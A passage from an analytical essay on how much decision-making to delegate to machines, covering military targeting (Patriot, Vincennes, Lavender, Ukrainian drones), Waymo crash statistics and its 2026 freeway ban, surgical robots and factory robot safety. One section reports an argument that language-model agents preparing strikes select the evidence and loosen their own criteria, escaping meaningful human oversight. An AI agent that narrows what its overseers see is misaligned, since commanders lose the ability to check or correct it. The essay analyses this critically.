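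One recommendation was to add altitude to the large screens in front of the captain. This would have let him check what his crew told him while still making the decision himself. Identifying aircraft is still difficult on modern ships. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy fighter after an attack by Houthi drones and missiles, and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes this to many problems, some of them systemic.

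### Target lists in Gaza

No public inquiry has examined Israel's use of AI in Gaza in comparable detail. The best-known account comes from Yuval Abraham, a journalist at +972 Magazine, who interviewed Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. According to Fortune's summary (2024), Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics of a militant they matched, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about "20 seconds" on each target to make sure he was male (Longreads, *Lavender*, 2024). The officers spoke anonymously, and Fortune could not verify what they said.

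The officers also said that Lavender was 90% accurate, a figure that Ynetnews reports came from random sampling by the intelligence unit. If it means that nine in ten people on the list were militants, a list of 37,000 would include 3,700 who were not. Checking that a target is male would catch women listed by mistake, but not men. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

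The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is a terrorist, and say that analysts must independently verify each target, according to a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024). Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the IDF, in a reply to the Guardian, described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. In that reply, the IDF also said that they aim only at military targets and follow the rules of proportionality and precaution.

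The two accounts cannot both be right about what the software did, but both could be partly right about the analysts, since officers could have been ordered to examine each target independently and still have spent only 20 seconds on it. Israel has not published review times or an error rate, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. It is also unclear how many people the IDF attacked because they were on the list.

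### Drones in Ukraine and the war in Iran

In Ukraine, both armies jam radio links, so a pilot often loses contact with a drone just before it reaches its target. Manufacturers have responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has marked and completes the attack alone. In *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Wood, Robbins and colleagues call this "last mile targeting" and warn that criticisms of one military AI system may not apply to another.

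This delegation can be fairly narrow. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds. At the rate assumed for the valley, the chance that a group of civilians arrives in that time is about one in 4,000. The pilot's judgement will therefore probably still hold, although a soldier may surrender in those seconds, or the software may lose the marked vehicle and follow the one beside it. A drone that loses its link and then searches for a new target has taken over a much larger decision. The wreckage may look the same in both cases, and neither army publishes how often such drones hit the wrong target.

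Even less is settled about AI in the 2026 war in Iran. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) writes that the war revealed how widely the US military uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Davidovic cites a March *New York Times* report that a preliminary investigation found the United States at fault for a strike on a school, an NBC report that Democrats had asked the Pentagon about the role of AI, and a website that called AI the likely cause. The finding of American fault does not show that software chose the school. To establish that, an investigator would need to know how the building became a target and what evidence the approving officer saw.

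### When an agent prepares the decision

Davidovic argues that a commander can lose control of targeting even if she approves every strike. The argument is about language-model agents that combine reports from many sensors and manage a battle. In one example, a commander tells an agent that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and asks it to find out which. The agent chooses which sensors to consult, notices a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and recommends a truck.

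The agent has decided what to look for and when to ask for help, and has interpreted the order and the evidence. Its memory can also change its standards. If shade from trees made a vehicle look the wrong colour last time, the agent may accept a lower level of confidence this time. Davidovic requires, at a minimum, that human judgement help explain why one target was hit and not another. A final approval does not meet that requirement if an agent has selected the evidence.

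Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer left out the man's alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's omission explains the mistake. Davidovic thinks testing the agent beforehand does not solve the problem, because the agent will later form plans that neither its developers nor the commander intended. Watching it work would require another AI, since no person could follow it in real time.

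In the Patriot case, the most important decision was the system's classification of the target, and the crew's minute of deliberation did little to change it. Because Patriot's criteria were fixed, investigators could find them and recommend narrower ones. An agent that adjusts its own criteria would be harder to investigate and correct.

The *Vincennes* fits the argument less well. People gathered and interpreted the reports there, and the captain depended just as much on what they passed on. In Davidovic's own comparison, a human police officer withholds the alibi. Distance from the evidence is therefore a problem for anyone who bases a decision on other people's work. The difference with an agent is that there may be no officer to question afterwards about why he left something out.

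The reports from Gaza suggest that when a reviewer has only 20 seconds, approval can be meaningless even if the software is not an agent and only produces a simple score. If the IDF's account is correct, an analyst with independent evidence can still make a real decision after software has proposed a name. Davidovic's argument is therefore persuasive for fast-moving battles and long target lists, but it goes too far if it also covers a planned strike on one building, where an analyst has a day to examine the original images and look for evidence the agent discarded.

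It is uncertain how far armies have already gone in using language-model agents. Davidovic found no public evidence that Lattice, a battle-management system made by Anduril, relies on one. But the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing, safeguards that do not rely on a language model to interpret them, and a limit on how far human judgement may be from the outcome.

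### Approval, advance limits and error rates

The cases differ as much in the quality of the evidence as in what the machines did.

| Case | What a person decided | Time to decide | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | To fire at what Patriot classed as a missile | About a minute | Documented by official inquiries |
| F/A-18, 2003 | To ready the launchers, which made them fire | Not established | Official inquiry; the officer's intention comes from Hawley |
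| Iran Air 655, 1988 | To fire, on the crew's mistaken reports | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Documented by an official inquiry and data tapes |
| Gaza | Whether to approve a listed person as a target | About 20 seconds | Reported by unnamed officers; Israel disputes it |
| Ukraine | Which target to mark before losing the link | Varies | Reported; no published error rates |
| Iran, 2026 | Not established | Not established | US fault reported; role of AI unproven |

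Requiring a person to approve each strike did not prevent mistakes when that person had no independent view of the target. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and the captain of the *Vincennes* had nearly four, but neither had a second source of information that could correct the first. A rule that requires a person's approval should therefore also specify what that person must be able to see.

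Advance limits also failed when they were loose or when people misunderstood them. Patriot could fire in self-defence only at missiles, but its software defined a missile so broadly that it classified a Tornado jet as one. Keeping the launchers on standby was a sensible limit, but an officer lifted it without realising that he was also giving the order to fire. Narrower criteria and protected corridors for returning aircraft would not have depended on anyone being alert in the final minute.

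None of this shows whether people or machines make fewer mistakes, because inquiries into disasters do not count the times an operator rightly refused to fire. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified. Armed forces could collect much of the missing data, since in 1988 the tapes from the *Vincennes* already recorded the system's measurements second by second and which buttons some of the crew pressed.

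## Applying the test to driverless cars

Armed forces publish very little about how often their weapons select the wrong target. Far more is public about driving, because American regulators make companies report crashes involving automated cars and police have long recorded human drivers' crashes. One company has enough evidence to justify delegating most driving decisions to its cars on city streets, but not yet on freeways. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026.

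### Who decides at each level

SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. The upper levels in the table follow *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, an American road safety institute that insurers fund.

| Level | What the car does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Gives warnings, or controls either steering or speed | Drives |
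| 2 | Controls both steering and speed | Watches the road constantly, ready to take over |
| 3 | Drives itself in stated conditions | Stays in the driver's seat and takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives itself in stated conditions | Need not supervise |
| 5 | Drives itself in all conditions | Need not supervise; no such car exists yet |

At Level 2 the driver is on the loop, supervising the system, and is prone to the same problems of attention that contributed to the fatal crash in Tempe. At Level 3 she may look away from the road, so safety depends on the handover from the car to her. A Level 4 taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over.

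The levels of driving automation rate a whole car, so they don't show who makes each decision, a limitation they share with other single scales of automation. A Level 4 car may still depend on a person for particular decisions, and that person may be in another country.

### What remote staff decide

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. When one of its cars cannot interpret a situation, it can send a question to a remote agent. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company told Congress these agents advise the cars but "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". Some US staff can move a stopped car forward at 2 miles an hour to clear a traffic lane, but by February 2026 they had done so only in training.

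The car therefore decides how to steer, when to brake and whether to ask for help. But if it asks a remote operator whether a lane is closed and acts on the answer, the operator has made the most important decision. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven companies and described how remote operators give approvals and clarifications in confusing situations. It found a "patchwork of safety practices" across the industry.

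According to Waymo (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. That may be plenty on an ordinary day. But during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars sent requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

### Waymo's record on city streets

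By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counted 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for comparable human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 180 crashes over the full distance instead of 1,020.

No one keeps a ready-made record of comparable human drivers, so Waymo constructed one:

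1. It took police records of passenger vehicles in injury crashes in the same counties, left out freeways, and divided by the miles that such vehicles drove.
2. It raised the result to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police.
3. It gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile.

Without the second step, the reduction would still be about 74%. The third step has more influence on comparisons between cities. Waymo's cars had similar injury crash rates in San Francisco (0.67) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmark was 6.71 in San Francisco and only 1.95 in Phoenix. The reductions of 90% and 71% therefore differ mainly because the human benchmarks differ.

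The benchmark still does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo's cars also sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. That probably explains little of the result, because crashes that inflated an airbag also fell by 82%, and airbags in Waymo's cars inflate whether or not anyone is inside. The comparison omits crashes in which the Waymo car made no contact, even if its behaviour may have contributed, because police data also omit vehicles that made no contact.

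The reduction varies a good deal by crash type. The middle columns show how many injury crashes Waymo would expect human drivers to have over the same distance and how many its cars had, whoever was at fault.

| Type of injury crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | −48% |
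| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Nearly half of the remaining crashes are rear-end collisions. These include crashes in which a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo car, and better software can prevent only some of those.

Some of these percentages are much less certain than the total because they are based on few crashes. Eight motorcycle crashes are consistent with a long-run average of 3.5 to 16, so the true reduction could be between 63% and 92% even if the benchmark is exactly right. Waymo had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag inflated, against an expected 13, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

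Waymo has a commercial interest in these results and chose the methods, but it takes the crashes from federally required reports and publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation. IIHS did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicate reports, kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 64 involving driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles. That was 68% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had, and there were 81% fewer injury crashes.

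IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. These figures cover all police-reportable crashes rather than injuries alone, so they do not contradict Waymo's, but they show how much the result depends on which crashes a researcher counts. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

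Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment. New cars alone therefore do not explain the advantage. The insurer Swiss Re led the study with Waymo, so the findings are less independent than those of the IIHS study.

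*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works without the missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across every company that reports crashes. Its results agree with Waymo's finding that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell most. The method cannot show whether another company's cars crash less often than people do.

Together, these studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets than the average driver would. Other companies still need to provide evidence that their own cars are safer.

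### Why deaths are harder to compare

Deaths are the harm people most want to prevent, but they are too rare to measure quickly. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher.

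The figure of about 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A single death would raise the required distance to roughly 435 million miles. RAND gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a car could pass the same test for injuries after about 4 million miles without one.

Passing the test would show only that driverless cars were no worse than human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's estimate that the cars would have to drive 5 billion miles to demonstrate a 20% reduction in deaths. The paper argues that the statistics behind such estimates are inaccurate when there are few crashes, and it proposes a different method.

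Waymo's 271 million miles are almost exactly RAND's first figure, but at the national rate human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over that distance. Waymo accepts that this is too few to compare and reports deaths together with serious injuries. In that combined category, its cars had about 3 crashes against an expected 58. This is encouraging, but deaths may not fall as much as serious injuries do. A car that rarely hits anything could still kill several people if it drove into a road crew at speed.

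The software also changes as the miles accumulate. Waymo was driving about four million miles a week in February. At that pace, 275 million miles take well over a year, and the total includes miles driven by versions no longer in use. Waymo therefore also relies on simulation. In its reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo chose and ran that test itself, so the result is weaker evidence than its record on the road.

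### How safe the law requires a car to be

Waymo's benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and at making the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

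Careful drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than average to match Waymo's cars. Nobody knows whether they do because, although crash records sometimes show that a driver was drunk or distracted, there are no records of how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo gives this lack of data as its reason for not publishing a comparison with careful drivers.

| Rules | Standard | How authorities enforce it |
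|---|---|---|
| UK, 2024 Act | As safe as careful and competent drivers | The government authorises vehicles before use |
| California | Safe in the approved operating conditions | The state issues permits, which it can restrict or suspend |
| US federal | Equipment standards and no unreasonable safety defect | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles; the regulator can require recalls |
| UN Regulation 157 | No foreseeable and preventable collisions | Authorities approve the system before sale |

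California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. To deploy its cars, a company must state their operating conditions and certify that, based on its own tests, it is satisfied the cars are safe. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can later remove one type of road from those conditions and leave the rest of the permit in place.

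Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that drive on motorway-type roads at up to 130 kilometres an hour. It includes a model of a careful driver who starts to brake 0.75 seconds after recognising a danger, so regulators can test a car against particular manoeuvres instead of waiting for crashes. The human driver has at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to bring itself to a stop. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation that would also cover driverless cars and require manufacturers to present a structured argument, with evidence, that their system is safe.

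The British and UN rules place the burden of proof on the company before it delegates driving to a system, as the presumption of human decision does. Under federal law in the United States, much of the scrutiny comes only after a defect appears. The British rules require a system to drive as well as a careful and competent driver. If regulators apply that standard to each kind of situation, it could also catch failures that an average safety record conceals, such as a car steering between traffic cones into a building site.

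### The freeway suspension of November 2026

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into roadworks in 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, describes six cars that drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned roadworks in Phoenix in April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area passed between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the roadworks, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

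Waymo stopped driving on freeways the next day and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. Its new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the cars when it detected a possible one. The company also made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a zone. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The repair did not last. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* describes three cars entering an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

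That same week, two highway patrol cars were weaving across the lanes of Interstate 280 to slow traffic behind them, a manoeuvre called a traffic break. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo car trying to pass them in the fast lane and then steering around an officer who swerved. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

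The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The order restricted the permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The order will stay in force until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

Waymo then paused freeway driving everywhere. Aguilar Prieto (2026) notes in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 areas. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, and Rivers reports that they cover all 4,488 of its vehicles. The company has no final repair for the problem with closed lanes, so it is keeping the cars off freeways.

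The other recall concerns people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, the officer was then temporarily obstructed, and the car was in a collision. Waymo finished updating the software for this on 6 November.

### Why the average missed it

These closed-lane incidents don't change the 82% figure because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and counts only crashes, and the company reported no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes. The comparison would not count a car that passed within a metre of a road worker without hitting anything.

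Miles are also a poor measure of this risk, because the cars could only make this mistake where a lane was closed. If Waymo's cars were still driving at least four million miles a week, they covered some 23 million miles in the 40 days to 9 November, so 11 incidents amount to one every two million miles. But their failure rate at closures would be 1% if they met 1,100 closures in that time, and 10% if they met 110. Outsiders cannot tell which is closer without a count of the closures that the cars handled correctly.

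The incidents also came in clusters, as shared errors do, with five cars on one day in April, seven in May and three in November.

Waymo's cars show a similar pattern around school buses. In a December 2025 recall (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), Waymo acknowledged that cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Claims Journal reports that regulators are investigating whether the repair failed, because most of the known violations came after it.

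The order banned the cars from freeways because of incidents in which nobody was hurt, but it let them keep driving on city streets, where they prevent about three injury crashes in every million miles. The ban does harm if passengers switch to human drivers on the freeway, though nobody can estimate that harm well until Waymo has enough freeway miles to compare. California was right to put the burden of proof back on the company, because people work on foot beside fast traffic and one repair had already proved inadequate.

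### Decisions that could return to a person

A car travelling at 65 miles an hour covers about 290 metres in ten seconds, so a remote agent who needed that long to study the picture would usually answer too late. People can keep a decision about a closed lane only if they make it earlier or the car can wait safely.

For planned roadworks, staff can make the decision before work begins by marking the closure on the cars' maps. The cars can then treat it as forbidden whatever their cameras detect. Waymo added measures of this kind after the spring incidents. These measures do not cover a closure that starts early, moves or follows a crash. When a car detects cones that its map does not show, it could stay in the open lanes or leave the freeway, and enter the closed lane only if a person confirms that traffic should go that way.

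Such a rule would help when a car detects the cones but gives them too little weight, not when it fails to recognise them. Detection therefore has to improve first, with a threshold low enough that the car sometimes asks a person unnecessarily.

In a traffic break, a police officer has already decided that everyone should stay behind, and the car only has to obey. Waymo could forbid its cars to pass a police vehicle that is slowing traffic unless an officer or a remote agent clears them to do so. Waiting needlessly would delay the car by a few minutes, while passing wrongly could send it into whatever the police were protecting. A similar rule is needed for when an officer's hand signals are interrupted. If a van hides the officer, a remote agent looking through the car's cameras can't see her either, so a car waiting at an intersection should stay there until she is visible again.

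Emergency services also need a way to reach a whole fleet at once. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets them instruct companies to keep driverless cars out of an area, so one decision by an incident commander can replace dozens of questions to remote staff.

Asking a person does not guarantee the right answer. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the bus's signals were on. The agent wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to the National Transportation Safety Board. A company that refers such decisions to its staff should measure staff errors too, ideally by testing them on recorded scenes where the right answer is known.

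To get the freeway decision back, Waymo could test its cars on closures with many layouts, including some that outside engineers design to confuse the cars. By the rule of three, 300 independent trials without a wrongful entry would show that the failure rate was probably below 1%. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how many closures the fleet meets, so Waymo should publish that number too.

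## Robots in surgery, factories and policing

A driverless car has to make most of its own decisions because a remote agent can't answer quickly enough. But Stanford Law School points out that a warehouse arm, a surgical robot and an autonomous vehicle do not need identical controls merely because they use the same kind of AI. A surgeon can usually pause before cutting, while a factory robot may have a fraction of a second to stop before it hits somebody. Police officers can also be short of time, but they may be deciding whether to hurt someone on purpose.

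### What surgical robots decide now

Most surgical robots only carry out a surgeon's movements. A surgeon using the da Vinci steers every instrument from a console, and hospitals have more than 10,000 of these robots. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) graded the autonomy of 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. The table shows how many robots they placed at each level. Its descriptions of the top two levels follow *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

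| Level | What the robot does | What the surgeon does | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assists with the surgeon's own movements | Controls it continuously | 42 |
| 2 | Carries out a preprogrammed action | Decides whether it should | 4 |
| 3 | Proposes a plan for the patient and carries it out | Reviews the plan and supervises | 3 |
| 4 | Performs a whole procedure | Intervenes very little | 0 |
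| 5 | Performs the operation alone | Nothing | 0 |

Of the three robots at level 3, one mills bone for hip and knee implants, one positions needles for prostate biopsies, and one harvests hair follicles for transplants. The bone-milling robot's software designs a procedure to fit the patient's anatomy, with the surgeon in the loop. The robot then cuts while the surgeon, now on the loop, watches the tool and a monitor.

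*Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 review, classifies laser eye surgery and the same kind of bone milling as level 4 because a machine removes the tissue. Lee and colleagues give more weight to who makes the plan. Both describe the same division of work, so a hospital learns more by asking who approves the plan and who can stop the cut than by asking what level the robot is.

Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data, although all three at level 3 did. For 44 of the robots, manufacturers used a route that requires them to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which a series of small changes, each compared with an earlier device, adds up to a much more complex machine. To keep the burden of proof on the manufacturer, a regulator would therefore have to ask for new evidence whenever a decision passes from surgeon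 to robot, however small the hardware change.

Bone suits automation because it is rigid, so a scan taken before the operation stays accurate during it. In 2025, Monogram Technologies completed what it called the first fully autonomous saw-based knee replacement on a patient, in Ahmedabad, India. According to MedTech Dive, the surgery was part of a trial of 102 operations with three months of follow-up. If none of the 102 patients suffered a particular complication, the true rate of that complication could still be almost 3%, by the rule of three.

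Zimmer Biomet, which bought Monogram, told investors it planned to launch the fully autonomous system in late 2027 or early 2028, according to MedTech Dive. In November Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy" as a new category of technology. The company's *Three Things You Won't Want to Miss* calls the system "surgeon-guided fully autonomous". That description makes sense only if the surgeon and the robot make different decisions.

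### The Johns Hopkins gallbladder experiment

Soft tissue is harder for robots to operate on because it stretches, bleeds and varies between patients. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, tested a robot on one part of a gallbladder removal, using organs from dead pigs. The robot had to close a duct and an artery with three clips each, then cut both. Hansen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ImitateCholec*, divided this work into 17 tasks, including the first grasp and the movements back to a starting position.

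The system has two parts. Every three seconds, a planner looks at recent camera images and gives an instruction in words, such as to place the second clip on the left tube. A second model turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement. If the planner judges that something has gone wrong, it replaces the instruction with a correction, such as to move the right gripper away.

The researchers trained both parts on about 18,000 demonstrations from 34 gallbladders. In some demonstrations, they deliberately put the instruments in the wrong place and then showed how to recover.

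The robot completed all 17 tasks on eight gallbladders it had not operated on before, without anyone steering it. The *SRT-H* project page shows it recovering from three errors: reaching for both tubes with one clip, overshooting a tube, and missing the gallbladder with its gripper. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that it moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer.

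ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation With Zero Help From Humans* exaggerates in its title. The robot did not perform a full operation, and people made some of the most important decisions beforehand:

- People had already dissected the training organs to expose the duct and the artery. In a patient, this is where a surgeon can mistake the main bile duct for the one to cut.
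- The researchers left out about 10% of organs when collecting the training data because their anatomy was abnormal, for example because the artery crossed the duct.
- People loaded the clips and changed the tools.
- A dead organ does not bleed or move with the patient's breathing.

Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% at the usual 95% confidence limit. Surgeons injure the main bile duct in well under 1% of gallbladder removals. Long procedures also require high reliability on each task. A robot that succeeds at each task 99% of the time would complete all 17 tasks only 84% of the time, and it would need a success rate of about 99.7% per task to complete 95% of procedures.

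Self-correction makes those figures less worrying, but only for mistakes that leave time for a second attempt. The planner selected the right corrective instruction 70% of the time. That may be good enough when a gripper misses, because the planner runs again three seconds later, but a corrective instruction can't undo a cut to the wrong tube.

A surgeon could keep this decision with little disruption to the operation. The robot already paused before each of the two cuts so that someone could replace the clip applier with scissors. A surgeon could use the same pause to check which tube the robot was about to cut.

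### Live animals in 2026

Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, moved from dead organs to live rabbits. They fitted sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits and used them to train a system to remove the appendix. The system then completed the operation in three of four other rabbits, controlling the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds each time. In the fourth, a joint-limit safeguard stopped the robot before the trained system could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

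The surgeon placed the instruments, could take over at any moment, and pressed a key to tell the robot which stage came next, including the cut. The researchers had hoped that software would recognise the stages from the camera, but it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. The robot could cut tissue quite well, but it could not reliably identify when to cut. It could also switch on the electric cutting current only when five conditions held, including closed jaws and an operator-controlled interlock.

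Yee and colleagues also used simulation to compare versions of the system that differed in how much of the image-processing network they had retrained. With more retraining, the system copied the recorded movements more closely, but the share of trials in which it strained dangerously against the entry point rose from 6% to 69%. The difference is large, though each version had only 16 trials. Manufacturers should therefore measure what a robot does to tissue rather than rely on how well it imitates a surgeon.

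Robots have progressed further with smaller surgical tasks. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot controlled the camera throughout complete soft-tissue operations in living bodies. The view was better and the reported workload lower than when a human assistant controlled it. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reports that its system held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal. Where to point the camera is a good first decision to delegate, because a surgeon notices a bad angle at once and can correct it.

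For now, surgeons plan the operation, make the decisions during it and keep the right to take over in an emergency, according to *Toward Autonomous Clinics*. This seems right for soft-tissue surgery, where *From the operating room to the cloud* finds that the evidence for autonomous AI is still mostly preclinical. That could change if a robot came to recognise a duct better than surgeons do, because asking a surgeon to confirm each cut could then make the results worse.

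### Why factories delegate stopping

In a factory, a person often can't keep the decision to stop. Suppose a worker walks towards a moving robot arm at 1.6 metres a second, a standard walking speed in safety calculations. The distance she covers before the arm is still is

distance = 1.6 × (reaction time + stopping time)

If a scanner and its controller react in 0.1 seconds and the arm takes another 0.3 seconds to stop, a person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres before it stops. If a supervisor has to see her and press a button, which might take 1.5 seconds, she covers 2.88 metres. Drivers in simulator studies took about 2.7 seconds to respond, and if the supervisor took that long, she would cover 4.8 metres.

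The full calculation in the standards adds the robot's motion, how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and the errors in measuring where the person and the robot are. If the arm approaches the worker at one metre a second and then brakes at a constant rate, its motion adds 0.25 metres to the distance needed for the automatic stop and 1.65 metres to the distance needed for the supervisor's. Before any allowance for reach or sensor error, the totals are 0.89 metres for the automatic stop and 4.53 metres for the supervisor's, so a factory that relied on the supervisor would have to keep much more floor space empty.

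People still make the important choices, but they make them before the robot starts work. Engineers set the safety distance, measure how long the arm takes to stop and decide what counts as a person in the way. In a fenced cell, a person normally also resets the robot after a stop, from a place where they can see that nobody is inside.

A needless stop usually delays production by a few seconds, but it can do more harm. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* notes that stopping a machine can be harmless during a planned changeover and disastrous during a time-sensitive process. Cutting power to a robot that is holding a heavy part above the floor could make its gripper let go. Engineers therefore have to choose a safe state for each task, and sometimes the robot should finish lowering the part before it stops.

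### Standards, learning robots and humanoids

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO (2025) revised in February 2025. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) explains that the first part sets requirements for manufacturers and the second for the firms that install robots in a workplace. The revision clarifies what safety functions must do and incorporates an earlier document on robots that share a space with people.

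The committee behind the standard discourages the word "cobot", short for collaborative robot. According to ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard*, "collaborative" describes the application, not the robot. An arm that can safely bump into someone while carrying a cardboard box is dangerous when it carries a knife. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* adds that the new version explicitly covers the parts a robot handles, its intended use and its safeguards. The manufacturer therefore can't decide for every customer what they should delegate to the arm.

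The European Union's new Machinery Regulation replaces the older directive on 20 January 2027. If a component uses machine learning to perform a safety function and its behaviour can evolve, an outside body must assess it before sale. A machine that learns must also stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

These rules encourage a sensible division of labour in which a learned model can choose how to pick up an unfamiliar object, while a simpler controller with fixed limits stops the arm if anyone comes too close. An error by the learned model may then break the object without injuring the worker. The arrangement is weaker if the factory also uses a learned model to detect people. Stanford Law School warns that simulations used for training may simplify friction, visibility or human movement, so a robot can pass its tests but fail on the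 factory floor. An update can also change how the robot behaves, so it needs testing again.

Humanoid robots are harder to stop than fixed arms. When a fixed arm loses power, its brakes can hold it still, but a robot on two legs falls over. To stop safely, it has to keep balancing or lower itself to the ground, and both depend on software and motors that may be the source of the fault. A robot 1.7 metres tall that topples after it has stopped walking could hit a worker standing still 1.7 metres away, nearly three times the 0.64 metres in the earlier example. ISO 10218 typically applies to fixed robots, and ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively.

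ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) describes a new kind of surgical robot, but a robot's human shape does not determine who makes the decisions. A surgeon could control a humanoid as completely as a da Vinci robot.

### Police robots

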